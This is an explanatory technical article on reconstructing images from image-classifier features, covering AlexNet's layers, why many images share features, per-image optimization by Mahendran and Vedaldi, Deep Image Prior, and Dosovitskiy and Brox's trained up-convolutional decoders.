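# Learned decoder networks for inverting image-classifier features

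## What it means to invert a classifier's features

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "school bus" or "soup bowl". Most classifiers are neural networks, which pass the picture through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. The numbers that a chosen layer produces for a picture x are the picture's features, usually written Φ(x). There are a few thousand of them, and a person can't tell what the picture shows by looking at them.

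Feature inversion means producing a picture from the features alone. Researchers do it mostly to learn what a classifier retains. If a yellow bus on the left side of the frame is reconstructed in the same color and place, its color and position presumably survived up to the layer the features came from. Inversion also matters for privacy, because in some systems a device computes the features and sends them to a server in place of the image. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) studies how well one can recover viewable images in that setting. It starts from the premise that features don't fully determine the image, so restoring it requires generating plausible details.

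There are two main ways to invert a classifier's features. Per-image optimization starts from an image, often random noise, and adjusts its pixels until its features match the target. The other way is to train a second network, a decoder, on many pairs of features and images. The trained decoder then produces an image from new features in a single pass. During training, the decoder also learns how photographs generally look, such as that grass is green. So when a reconstruction contains green grass, the green may have come from the features or from the training photographs.

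### The layers of AlexNet

The early experiments on deep classifiers used AlexNet or close copies of it. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained the network on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, CONV1 to CONV5, and three fully connected layers, FC6 to FC8.

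The input image is a grid of 227 × 227 pixels with three color values each, or 154,587 numbers. CONV1 slides 96 small filters over this grid in steps of four pixels. Each filter is an 11 × 11 pattern of weights. At every position, the network multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds the products, so the result is large where the patch resembles the pattern. This gives a 55 × 55 grid with 96 numbers at each position. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces every negative number with zero. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 window and shrinks the grid to 27 × 27. Finally, a normalization step scales each value according to the activity of neighboring filters.

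The later convolutional layers repeat this with variations, and pooling follows only CONV2 and CONV5. Every unit in FC6 receives every number from CONV5, so the grid disappears. FC6 and FC7 each output 4,096 numbers. FC8 outputs 1,000 scores called logits, one per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

The table below gives the size of each layer's output after ReLU, pooling and normalization, following the convention of *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015). The last column, from *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014), gives the width of the image patch that can influence a single number in that output.

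| Layer | Output | Count of numbers | Patch width in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONV1 | 27 × 27 × 96 | 69,984 | 19 |
| CONV2 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 43,264 | 67 |
| CONV3 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 64,896 | 99 |
| CONV4 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 64,896 | 131 |
| CONV5 | 6 × 6 × 256 | 9,216 | 195 |
| FC6 | 4,096 | 4,096 | whole image |
| FC7 | 4,096 | 4,096 | whole image |
| FC8 | 1,000 | 1,000 | whole image |

### Why many images share the same features

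Any image that the classifier maps to a given set of features is a pre-image of those features. Features in the deep layers of AlexNet must have many pre-images, because they take up far fewer bits than the input picture. The picture takes up about 1.24 million bits at 8 bits per color value, while the FC6 features take up about 131,000 at 32 bits per number. There are therefore roughly 2 to the power of 1.1 million possible pictures for every possible FC6 vector. Nearly all of these pictures are colored static. The count doesn't show which differences between recognizable pictures disappear, because that depends on the layers.

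ReLU removes some differences between images. If a change to the image moves a number from −5 to −2, ReLU turns both values into zero, so the next layer receives the same input. According to *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019), the set of inputs that produce a particular ReLU output can be empty, a single point or a whole region. In *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) altered an image of a "3" until it looked like a "6", and again until it looked like a "4", without changing any of the 100 first-layer features in a small network for handwritten digits.

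In a wider network, with 3,500 units in the first layer and 784 pixels in the input, they found that whether the features determined the image depended on the image. When at least 784 units were positive, only one image could have produced the features. When fewer than about 720 were positive, infinitely many could have. A layer with more units than the image has pixels can therefore still lose information about some images.

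Max-pooling also discards the position of the largest value inside each window. Training tends to remove more information, since a classifier only has to get the label right. Krizhevsky and his coauthors randomly shifted the color and brightness of their training images, because an object's identity doesn't depend on the lighting, and this cut the error rate by more than one percentage point. Such training favors features that change little with the lighting.

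Behrmann and colleagues call a network F invariant to a change Δx in the image x if the features stay the same, so that F(x) = F(x + Δx). They distinguish this from robustness, where the features change by at most some small ε. Robustness causes similar trouble for inversion, because if a large change in the image barely changes the features, a tiny error in the features can correspond to a large error in the reconstruction. Activation functions that never map two inputs to the same output, such as the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, only replace invariance with this sensitivity to error.

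### What the features contribute and what the prior contributes

Most pre-images look like noise, so every inversion method needs some way to prefer the ones that look like photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) call these "natural pre-images" in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*. A method's assumptions about how images look are its image prior. A person can write the prior by hand as a formula, such as a penalty on abrupt changes between neighboring pixels, or a network can learn it from data.

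Bayes' rule shows how prior and features combine. Write φ for the features at hand. Then

p(x|φ) ∝ p(x) p(φ|x).

The left side is the probability that x was the original image, given the features. On the right, p(x) is the prior, the probability of meeting the image x at all before anyone has looked at any features. The factor p(φ|x) is the probability that x would give the features φ. A trained classifier involves no chance, so this factor simply sorts images into two groups: it rules out every image whose features differ from φ and treats all the others alike. For two images x₁ and x₂ that both have the right features, it cancels, and

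p(x₁|φ) / p(x₂|φ) = p(x₁) / p(x₂).

In other words, the features determine the set of candidates, and any preference among the candidates comes from the prior.

Dosovitskiy and Brox call the direct use of Bayes' rule infeasible because nobody can write down p(x) for natural photographs. They instead train a decoder to give a single best guess, and the prior enters through the training images. In one experiment, they computed hand-designed features from grayscale versions of photographs and trained the decoder to return color images. The features held no color, so all the color in the output came from the prior. The decoder often colored sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, but it left other areas gray or gave them the wrong color.

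### Two meanings of "inverse" and two ways to measure error

To invert a function can mean two different things once several inputs share an output. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, state the difference in terms of what should match at the end:

- A left inverse recovers the original image. Applied to Φ(x), it returns approximately x.
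- A right inverse finds an image with the right features. Applied to φ, it returns some image whose features are approximately φ.

An exact left inverse exists only if no two images have the same features, so the deep layers of AlexNet do not have one. A right inverse exists for any features that came from an image, and there are usually a great many. Per-image optimization searches for a right inverse, because it compares features. A decoder trained on the pixel difference between its output and the original image approximates a left inverse as closely as the features and the prior allow.

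Each aim has its own error measure. Image-space error is the distance between the pixel values of the original and the reconstruction, and feature-space error is the distance between their features. A raw distance is hard to interpret, since 0.1 is large if all feature vectors lie close together and negligible if they lie far apart. Researchers therefore usually divide by the average distance between two different test images, or between their features. An error of 0% is then a perfect match, and an error of 100% is no better than returning a random test image.

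An error of 100%, the typical distance between two independent images, is a rather generous benchmark. A decoder that ignores the features and always outputs the average of all test images would have an error of about 71%, using root-mean-square distances, because two independent images differ from each other by √2 times as much as each differs from the average. An image-space error of 60% is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

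The two errors can differ sharply. For AlexNet's FC6 layer, Dosovitskiy and Brox report that Mahendran and Vedaldi's per-image optimization had a feature-space error of 19% but an image-space error of 80%. The optimized images looked little like the originals. Dosovitskiy and Brox's own decoder, trained on pixel differences alone, had a lower image-space error of 46% but a feature-space error of 79%. Even a low image-space error can be misleading. As they point out, a plain gray image has half the error of a black-and-white stripe pattern that is correct except for a shift by one stripe.

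### An apple whose color the features do not record

A made-up example shows how the choice of method affects what a viewer learns. Suppose a classifier's features record an apple's shape but not its color. In the training images, 70% of the apples are red, with RGB values of (200, 30, 30), and the other 30% are green, with values of (60, 160, 40). Nothing else in the images is correlated with the apples' color. The task is to produce a picture of one apple from its features.

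A decoder that minimizes squared pixel error outputs the expected pre-image, which is the average of all natural images that could have produced the features, weighted by their probability given those features. If the features leave a 0.7 probability that an apple is red and a 0.3 probability that it is green, the output color is 0.7 × (200, 30, 30) + 0.3 × (60, 160, 40) = (158, 69, 33), which is brown, even though the training set contains no brown apple. A viewer who knows how the decoder works may suspect that this brown is an average, but the decoder would output the same color if the features recorded hue and the apple really was brown.

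Per-image optimization gets the shape right but can't determine the hue, because the features match equally well whatever the hue is. The resulting hue depends on the starting image and on the regularizer, the penalty that serves as a handwritten prior. If the regularizer favors muted colors, the apple comes out grayish. Different starting images may produce different hues, which suggests that the features don't determine hue, but some of those apples might be blue, and the mix of colors need not match that of real apples.

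If the features don't record the apple's color, a decoder that is trained for realism and always gives the same output for the same features tends to return a red apple every time, because a brown one would look unrealistic. The picture is convincing, but it looks just like the one the decoder would return if the features did record that the apple was red.

A correct sampler draws at random from p(x|φ). Given the same features repeatedly, it returns a red apple 70% of the time and a green one 30%, always with the same shape. It is the only one of the four methods that reliably shows that the hue is missing from the features.

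The advantage of sampling extends beyond this example. In *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones*, Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues (2022) prove that, among methods for restoring degraded images, only a sampler from p(x|φ) can both match its input exactly and produce outputs with the same statistics as real images. The always-red decoder fails the second condition because all of its apples are red instead of 70%. A deterministic decoder could come close to the right mix only by letting some irrelevant detail determine the color, for example by making apples green when the stem is slightly to the left. Ohayon and colleagues call such behavior erratic and observed it in trained networks. Anyone who slightly changed the features given to such a decoder to find which ones encode color would wrongly conclude that the stem features do.

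Samplers can fail too. The same researchers found that networks trained to produce varied outputs often produce nearly identical ones. A sampler with this defect would keep returning red, and a viewer would conclude that the features specify the color. Agreement between samples is therefore evidence about the features only to the extent that the sampler is reliable.

Neither error measure reflects any of this. Feature-space error is zero for all four methods because hue does not affect the features. In image space, the expected squared error per pixel is 7,686 for the brown apple, 10,980 for the apple that is always red and 15,372 for the sampler, so the sampler, the most informative method, has twice the error of the brown average. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) gives a general bound on the unavoidable error: if two images share the same features, any single output differs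 from at least one of them by at least half the distance between them. The red and the green in the example are about 191 units apart, so every answer is off by at least about 96 for one of the possible apples.

If the original apple was green and the decoder returns a red one, the red is hallucinated detail, meaning content that the prior supplied and the features do not determine. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) uses the term only for such content that is also untrue to the original. The broader definition is more useful for studying features, because even a correct red would be a guess and would not show what the classifier retained.

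The apple example assumes that we know what the features contain. With a real classifier, the experimenter is trying to find that out, and the better the decoder, the harder it is to tell which details it guessed. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a survey of ways to picture what networks respond to, found that learned priors give the most photorealistic images but can leave it unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior. If a decoder returns a dog with a red collar, the collar may have come from the features, or the decoder may have added it because dogs in the training photographs often wear one.

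## Mahendran and Vedaldi's search for one image at a time

In 2014, a year before Dosovitskiy and Brox presented their first decoders, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of AlexNet without training a second network. They reconstructed each image separately, starting from random noise and optimizing for a few hundred steps.

Two short formulas contain all of the method's assumptions about photographs. This makes the method a useful baseline for learned decoders, which pick up an unknown amount about photographs from their training images.

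### The objective

For target features φ, the search tries to find the image x that minimizes

E(x) = ‖Φ(σx) − φ‖² / ‖φ‖² + λ_α R_α(x) + λ_V R_V(x).

The first term measures how badly the features match. Dividing by ‖φ‖² scales it so that a perfect match gives 0 and an image whose features are all zero gives 1. The constant σ is the average length of a natural image, treated as a vector of pixel values. It lets x have a length of about 1, which keeps the terms comparable in size.

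The second term, R_α(x) = Σ|xᵢ|^α with α = 6, keeps the pixel values in a normal range. The sixth power makes the penalty small for ordinary values and large for extreme ones, since doubling a value multiplies its penalty by 64. Without such a term, the pixel values could drift because normalization layers largely cancel changes in overall contrast.

The third term is total variation, which penalizes differences between neighboring pixels:

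R_V(x) = Σ [(x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²]^(β/2).

Here i and j are the row and column of a pixel. The exponent β visibly affects the reconstruction. Suppose the brightness has to rise by 100 along a row. With β = 1, the penalty is 100 whether the rise happens in a single jump or in ten steps of 10, so it doesn't discourage abrupt jumps. Mahendran and Vedaldi found isolated spikes in their reconstructions with this setting. With β = 2, the penalty is 10,000 for the single jump and 1,000 for the ten steps. This removed the spikes but also blurred real edges. They used β = 2 anyway, so some of the blur in their pictures comes from the prior.

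The weight λ_α stayed the same throughout. For λ_V, the weight of the smoothness penalty, they tried 0.5, 5 and 50.

### Gradient descent from noise

When people train a network, they use backpropagation to calculate how the error would change with each weight. Mahendran and Vedaldi leave the weights alone and carry the calculation all the way down to the pixels. The result is the gradient ∇E(x), which gives the effect of each pixel on the objective. Each step then updates a running average μ of recent gradients and moves the image along it:

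μ ← 0.9 μ − η ∇E(x), x ← x + μ.

Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the step size η fixed for a few hundred steps, then cut it tenfold and continued until the image barely changed. In their 2015 extension, they ran 300 steps and shifted the image randomly by a few pixels before each one. Early layers skip many positions in the image, and the shifts spread the corrections over the pixels in between, which generally gives sharper images.

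The search starts from noise, so its only information about the original photograph is the features φ. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured error between features rather than pixels because they wanted reconstructions that differ from the original and from each other. These differences reveal invariances in the features.

### Results on 100 photographs

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested the method on 100 ImageNet validation images not used to train AlexNet. The table gives the average feature-space error for each strength of the smoothness penalty. Bold marks the strength they chose for each layer.

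| Layer | λ_V = 0.5 | λ_V = 5 | λ_V = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONV1 | **20.3%** | 28.2% | 48.1% |
| CONV2 | 15.9% | **18.4%** | 32.4% |
| CONV3 | 16.5% | **15.1%** | 26.9% |
| CONV4 | 13.8% | **14.0%** | 23.9% |
| CONV5 | 16.6% | 15.5% | **19.0%** |
| FC6 | 15.8% | 13.7% | **18.7%** |
| FC7 | 10.5% | 10.8% | **15.5%** |
| FC8 | 5.3% | 5.9% | **8.5%** |

The search at FC8 has 154,587 pixel values to adjust and only 1,000 numbers to match, so a close match is easy to find. The low errors at the bottom therefore do not mean that FC8 holds more information about the image than CONV1.

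The reconstructed images show the loss of information much better than the reconstruction errors do. Reconstructions from the first few layers are nearly exact copies, and those from the later convolutional layers still look like the original photograph, but fuzzier. From FC6 onward, the reconstructions break up into parts that resemble those of the original but sit in different places. For an image of a flamingo, the reconstruction from FC7 or FC8 shows several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different positions and sizes. FC8 still retains more than a class label, since even an abstract pattern that belongs to none of the 1,000 classes keeps its distinctive visual features when reconstructed from that layer.

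In the 2015 extension, Mahendran and Vedaldi repeated the reconstructions on VGG-VD-16, a deeper classifier with smaller filters. Reconstructions of a spoonbill from one of the network's last convolutional layers differed in the position of the legs. In reconstructions from FC7, a monkey's eye was about 20% too large, and the patches of the abstract pattern were about 70% too large.

Mahendran and Vedaldi raised the smoothness penalty tenfold partway through CONV2 and tenfold again at CONV5, because this made the deeper reconstructions easier to read. Part of the growing fuzziness in deeper layers therefore comes from the heavier penalty, and their pictures do not show how much.

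Another of their experiments avoids this problem. The early filters of AlexNet form two groups that work independently up to the end of CONV2. When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each group separately, one gave mostly coarse color and the other mostly fine differences in brightness. The prior doesn't favor color for one group and brightness for the other, so the difference between the groups must come from the features.

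### Close matches that do not look like photographs

With a weaker smoothness penalty, the pictures barely resembled natural images, although their features still matched the target very closely. At FC8, reducing λ_V from 50 to 0.5 even reduced the mismatch from 8.5% to 5.3%.

Counting dimensions helps explain why. Near any given image, a small change to the pixels affects the 1,000 logits in at most 1,000 independent ways. That leaves at least 153,587 independent directions in which the image can change with almost no effect on the logits. The feature term barely changes along those directions, so much of the initial noise can stay in the picture. Training does not help either, because a classifier trained on photographs does not learn how to treat static. The smoothness penalty removes the noise.

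A low feature-space error therefore doesn't show which of several reconstructions to trust. In the 2015 study, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the search from 24 starting images for each of 24 photographs. Except at the strongest regularization, the errors for a given photograph had a standard deviation of only about 0.02, so by this criterion the reconstructions were about equally good. Checking only whether the classifier gives a reconstruction the same label as the original is an even looser test. With a suitable penalty, more than 80% of reconstructions passed it in most cases, including some very odd pictures from the deepest layers.

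Using the criterion to set the strength of the prior also leads to the wrong choice. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed 13 people pairs of reconstructions with different amounts of regularization and asked which was easier to understand. Some regularization always beat none, and for very deep layers people clearly favored the strong setting. Mahendran and Vedaldi had also chosen the settings in the table partly by eye, so human judgment about what a photograph should look like enters a method that otherwise uses very little of it.

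Later work confirmed the gap on other networks. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested more than a dozen architectures. They generated images that matched a natural image's activations at one layer and asked people to sort them into 16 classes. Images matched to deep layers looked like noise, and people did little better than chance, according to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025). Adversarial training of the classifier helped most but did not close the gap.

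*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that matching the late layers of several networks at once can produce natural-looking, recognizable images. Noise that matches one network's features apparently often fails to match another's. But the additional networks act partly as a prior, so the image no longer shows what any single classifier retained.

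### For and against a weak prior

Mahendran and Vedaldi's prior contains no knowledge of particular objects, which is an advantage because, although its smoothness penalty can blur a beak, it can't add one. The prior is also simple enough that one can work out what it could have contributed to a reconstruction. For example, some reconstructions from deep layers had large green areas. Because the penalty treats all color channels alike, Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the green probably came from the network. It would be harder to rule out a learned prior as the source.

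The weak prior rules out one source of invented detail, but the classifier's own knowledge of objects is another. When Mahendran and Vedaldi dropped the target features and maximized the logit for "tree frog" instead, they got recognizable parts of frogs. A frog's eye in an FC8 inversion may therefore reflect what the classifier learned about frogs in general rather than the eye in that particular photograph.

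A search with a weak prior can miss information that the features hold. Even if the images that match the features include a clear picture of the original, the search may stop at a smeared one because both incur the same penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi took the lack of detail in their deepest reconstructions as a sign that the network captures only a sketch of each object. That conclusion holds only if a better search would not have found more detail.

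### Deep Image Prior

A better search did find more. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, removed the smoothness penalty and let a second network draw the image. Unlike a decoder, this network has had no training. It has random weights θ and receives a fixed block of random numbers z as its input. The search adjusts the weights, where Mahendran and Vedaldi adjusted the pixels, and minimizes

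‖Φ(f_θ(z)) − φ‖²,

where f_θ(z) is the image that the network produces. For the next photograph, the weights start again from random values.

The network acts as a prior because it reaches some images much sooner than others, although the default version has about two million weights and can reproduce almost any image, including static. When Ulyanov and colleagues fitted the network directly to different images, the error fell quickly for a photograph and for the same photograph with added noise, but slowly for the photograph with its pixels shuffled and for pure noise. For most uses they therefore limit the number of steps, so that the network forms the image but not the noise.

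On AlexNet, the untrained network gave much clearer images than total variation. The difference was greatest at FC6 and FC7, where total variation still gave noisy images and the untrained network often gave recognizable ones. Both methods used the same features, and neither prior was learned from photographs, so the extra content most likely came from the features or the classifier's weights, and total variation had failed to recover it. Ulyanov and colleagues base this comparison on example images and give no error figures.

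Ulyanov and colleagues also compared their pictures with those of Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder. They judged their own at least as natural, and more informative because the decoder tended toward an average. Their prior has no bias toward a training set, but it tends to repeat similar patches across an image, because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. When they used it to fill holes in photographs, it continued the surrounding texture. Repeated fur or foliage in an inversion could likewise be hallucinated.

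### Why convolutional layers are nearly invertible

All these methods reconstruct images well from the early and middle layers, even though ReLU and max-pooling discard information. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) offers an explanation based on compressive sensing, the theory of recovering a signal from incomplete measurements when the signal is made up of only a few components.

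They first consider ReLU. Trained filters often come in pairs of opposite sign, w and −w. If the response to w is −5, ReLU turns it into 0, but the response to −w is 5 and passes through unchanged. Subtracting the second output from the first gives −5, so the two outputs together preserve the original response.

For pooling, they assume that the layer's input x is a sum of a few filter patterns. If each row of a matrix W is one filter at one position, then x = Wᵀz, where z lists how strongly each pattern appears at each position. They also assume that each filter appears in at most one position, so most entries of z are zero. The layer computes Wx, and pooling keeps the largest response of each filter. If the patterns barely overlap, these responses are close to the entries of z, and multiplying them by Wᵀ approximately restores x.

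The theory expresses "barely overlap" as a condition on every z of this sparse kind:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wᵀz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

Gilbert and colleagues prove that random filters satisfy this with high probability if they are large enough relative to the number of active patterns. They then prove a limit on the error of the reconstruction x̂:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ [5δ₂ / (1 − δ₁)] · √[(1 + δ₂) / (1 − δ₂)] · ‖x‖.

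Here δ₁ is the distortion for one sparse signal and δ₂ is the distortion for a combination of two. If both are 0.05, the error is at most about 28% of the length of x. If both are 0.15, the limit is above 100%, which even an all-zero reconstruction would meet. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the patterns overlap very little.

The filters of real classifiers overlap a lot. Gilbert and colleagues measured the largest similarity between any two patterns in each layer of VGGNet, a 16-layer classifier. In the second layer it was 0.73, compared with 0.12 for random filters of the same size. They acknowledge that this overlap contradicts their assumptions. The condition still held up well when they tested it on activations from one of the last convolutional layers, with deviations of roughly 0.05.

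They admit other gaps too. The theorem covers only one layer, and they leave the extension to several layers for future work. It assumes that pooling covers all positions of a filter, whereas real networks pool over small windows. It also leaves out the pooling switches, which record where in each window the largest value was.

Gilbert and colleagues turned reconstructed activations into pictures with a trained decoding network that also received the switches. At the fourth pooling layer, the image error was 38% of the original image's length as a vector when their method had reconstructed the activations using VGGNet's filters. With completely random activations, the error was 44%, and rough object shapes were still visible. So most of what those pictures show came from the switches and the decoding network. The theory makes it plausible that a single convolutional layer loses little information,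 but this test adds only weak support for the same claim about deep layers.

### Per-image optimization today

Researchers still use pixel optimization to inspect new networks, in a form close to the original. *Hypersolid* (2026), which proposes a new way to train image representations, uses it to show what those representations retain. The search starts with a 28 × 28 pixel image and enlarges it in stages to 224 × 224, with 4,000 steps at each of five sizes. It still relies on total variation and random shifts.

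Others search for one image at a time because they distrust learned priors. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, wanted to know how much noise they could add to an image's features and still recover the image. They used the untrained network of *Deep Image Prior* rather than a pretrained generator, whose training data might bias the result. They measured the noise by correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the original and the noisy features. They could recover the image up to an average distance of 0.81 in the first layer of the classifier VGG19, 0.73 at the start of its third block of layers, and 0.11 at the start of its fifth.

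An untrained network also removes noise by itself, so some of this tolerance could come from the prior. To check, Onoo and colleagues added the noise directly to the pixels, without a classifier, and found a limit of 0.32. Redundancy in the features must therefore explain part of the much higher limits for the early layers. Few inversion studies separate the two effects so directly.

In the same study, the search was unstable on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and often returned a picture of a single uniform color. The search may have got stuck at a poor solution, so this doesn't prove that CLIP's features lack the information needed to reconstruct the image.

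Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, measured the gap between matching an image's features and recovering the image itself. Shu ran 2,000 optimization steps on 16 images with the ResNet18 classifier, which took about 24 seconds per image. The features of the results had a cosine similarity of 0.958 to the target, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Their pixels had a similarity of only 0.035 to those of the originals, and reconstructions from different starting noise were hardly more similar to each other, at 0.101.

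Shu's alternative takes 0.14 seconds and reaches a pixel similarity of 0.939, but it also uses the classifier's derivatives at the original image, and computing those requires the image itself. When Shu combined one image's features with another's derivatives, the output had a similarity of 0.939 to the image that supplied the derivatives and 0.034 to the one that supplied the features.

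## Dosovitskiy and Brox's up-convolutional decoder

Mahendran and Vedaldi's method runs a new search for every image. In 2015, Dosovitskiy and Brox moved most of this work into a training phase. They trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet and for three older kinds of hand-designed features. A trained decoder turns features into an image in about 5 milliseconds on a GPU, while the search takes about 6 seconds.

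A decoder's prior over photographs is spread across millions of trained weights, so finding out what it adds to a reconstruction requires experiments.

### Why squared error gives an average image

Training minimizes the squared distance between the original image x and the decoder's output f(φ), averaged over natural images:

E ‖x − f(φ)‖².

Dosovitskiy and Brox state that the best possible f returns the expected pre-image. They give no proof, but a short one exists. Take one feature vector φ₀, and let m be the average of all natural images with those features, weighted by their probability. For any output y,

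‖x − y‖² = ‖x − m‖² + 2(x − m)·(m − y) + ‖m − y‖².

Now average both sides over the images that have the features φ₀. The difference m − y is the same for all of them, and x − m averages to zero because m is the mean. The middle term therefore disappears:

E[‖x − y‖² | φ₀] = E[‖x − m‖² | φ₀] + ‖m − y‖².

Only the last term depends on y, and it is zero exactly when y = m. The same holds for every other feature vector, so the best decoder always returns the average.

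The other term is the variance among images that share the features, which no decoder can reduce. In the earlier example of the apple with unknown color, it is the error of 7,686 that remained even for the brown average. Dosovitskiy and Brox treat blur as a sign of invariance, because the average of the candidate images is sharp only where they agree.

This holds for an ideal decoder. A real one learns from a limited set of photographs, nearly all of which have their own feature vector, so there is usually only one training image per vector. The averaging happens because the decoder gives similar outputs for similar features. A decoder that is too small or poorly trained also ignores useful differences between feature vectors, which adds blur that the classifier did not cause. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) attributes the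 poor quality of earlier reconstructions from logits to weak inversion methods rather than missing information. A blurred area is therefore only weak evidence that the classifier discarded something.

An average also hides how ambiguous the features are, as the apple example showed. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that samples may show this ambiguity better.

### From 1,000 logits to a picture

The decoder for FC8 receives 1,000 logits and outputs a color image of 128 × 128 pixels, or 49,152 numbers. It has three fully connected layers followed by five up-convolutions:

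| Step | Output |
|---|---|
| Input: FC8 logits | 1,000 |
| Three fully connected layers | 4,096 each |
| Rearrangement into a grid | 4 × 4 × 256 |
| Up-convolution 1 | 8 × 8 × 256 |
| Up-convolution 2 | 16 × 16 × 128 |
| Up-convolution 3 | 32 × 32 × 64 |
| Up-convolution 4 | 64 × 64 × 32 |
| Up-convolution 5 | 128 × 128 × 3 |

An up-convolution first doubles the height and width of the grid by replacing each value with a 2 × 2 block that has the value in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Then 5 × 5 filters slide over the larger grid and fill the gaps with weighted sums of nearby values. A filter covers four, six or nine of the original values, depending on its position. A leaky ReLU follows every layer and multiplies negative numbers by 0.2. The decoder has about 40 million weights, 93% of them in the fully connected layers.

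The outputs of AlexNet's convolutional layers are still arranged in a grid, so their decoders start with three convolutional layers instead of fully connected ones. The decoder for CONV5 turns a 6 × 6 grid into a 192 × 192 pixel image.

To train the decoders, Dosovitskiy and Brox passed the ImageNet training photographs through AlexNet, whose weights they left unchanged. They adjusted each decoder's weights with Adam, a common form of gradient descent, using 64 images per step. The shallower decoders went through the training set 15 times and the deeper ones up to 60 times, or about 1.2 million steps. Dosovitskiy and Brox measured reconstruction errors on photographs from the ImageNet validation set.

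The loss compares pixels, so training the decoder never requires the derivative of the features with respect to the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search does require it, so they had to rebuild two kinds of handmade features out of network layers before they could invert them. This would not help with features such as local binary patterns, which record only whether each neighbor of a pixel is brighter than the pixel itself. A tiny change in brightness usually changes none of these comparisons, so the derivative would not show which way to adjust the pixels. A decoder needs only examples of images and their features, and Dosovitskiy and Brox point out that these features could even be recordings from a brain.

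### Colors that the features do not contain

Handmade features are a good place to start, because their definitions make clear what they leave out. Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted three kinds that were common in computer vision before deep networks:

| Features | What they record | Image-space error |
|---|---|---|
| HOG (histogram of oriented gradients) | How strongly brightness changes in each direction, in cells of 8 × 8 pixels | 24% |
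| SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) | Brightness changes around distinctive points, with each point's position, size and orientation | 28% |
| LBP (local binary patterns) | How often each pattern of brighter and darker neighbors occurs, in cells of 16 × 16 pixels | 38% |

The SIFT decoder had to rotate and scale scattered pieces, about 3,000 in one example, and join each to its neighbors. The result still looked natural and only slightly blurry.

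All three kinds of features came from grayscale photographs. The decoders still got many colors right, such as those of grass and sky, but they left people in one photograph gray and sometimes produced a wrong color.

Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016), in *Colorful Image Colorization*, explain why this is possible. The texture and content of a scene often suggest its colors, since grass is typically green and the sky blue. They also explain the gray areas. Squared error favors the mean of the possible colors, which tends to be grayish. They trained the same network in two ways, once with squared error and once with a method that predicts a probability for each of 313 colors and gives extra weight to rare ones. People mistook the squared-error colors for the real ones in 21% of trials and the other method's colors in 32%. Perfect coloring would have reached 50%.

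The colors in these reconstructions are the clearest evidence of what the decoder itself contributes, because even correct colors are hallucinated detail. If someone dyed a lawn blue without changing how it looks in grayscale, the HOG features would stay the same, and the decoder would still return a green lawn.

The HOG, SIFT and LBP features don't contain color, but their decoders usually produced the same colors for a given photograph because they had learned from the same training photographs. If the features were unfamiliar, an experimenter might take this agreement as a sign that all three contain the color.

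### Brightness in HOG reconstructions

The HOG decoder also reproduced brightness well, with dark regions coming out dark. This surprised Dosovitskiy and Brox, because HOG divides the brightness changes in each area by their overall strength, which should remove information about absolute brightness. The division includes a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which could have preserved some of that information. To test this, they multiplied all pixel values of the input by 10 or by 0.1. The reconstruction hardly changed, which rules out the constant as the explanation.

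Dosovitskiy and Brox suggest three other explanations. First, gradients of similar strength in all directions probably come from noise, whereas a single dominant direction indicates a real edge. Second, the decoder can add up brightness changes across the image. If many edges go from dark to light toward the right, the right side is probably brighter. Third, the decoder can recognize the content and rely on how bright such scenes usually are. They did not test these explanations separately, but they found that to estimate brightness well, the decoder needed a part that combines information from large areas of the image.

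The explanations differ on where the brightness comes from. HOG encodes whether an edge goes from dark to light or from light to dark, so differences in brightness between regions can come from the features. The decoder must supply the overall brightness, since an image and a copy ten times as bright give almost the same reconstruction. It supplies a level typical of photographs, which matches the test images because most of them have normal exposure.

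### Why pixel error favors the decoder

On HOG, the decoder's image-space error is 24%, compared with 63% for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search and 61% for HOGgles. HOGgles uses two matched dictionaries, one of HOG patterns and one of image patches. It finds a few HOG patterns that add up to the given features and then adds up the corresponding patches. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) extended HOGgles to produce several different images for the same features.

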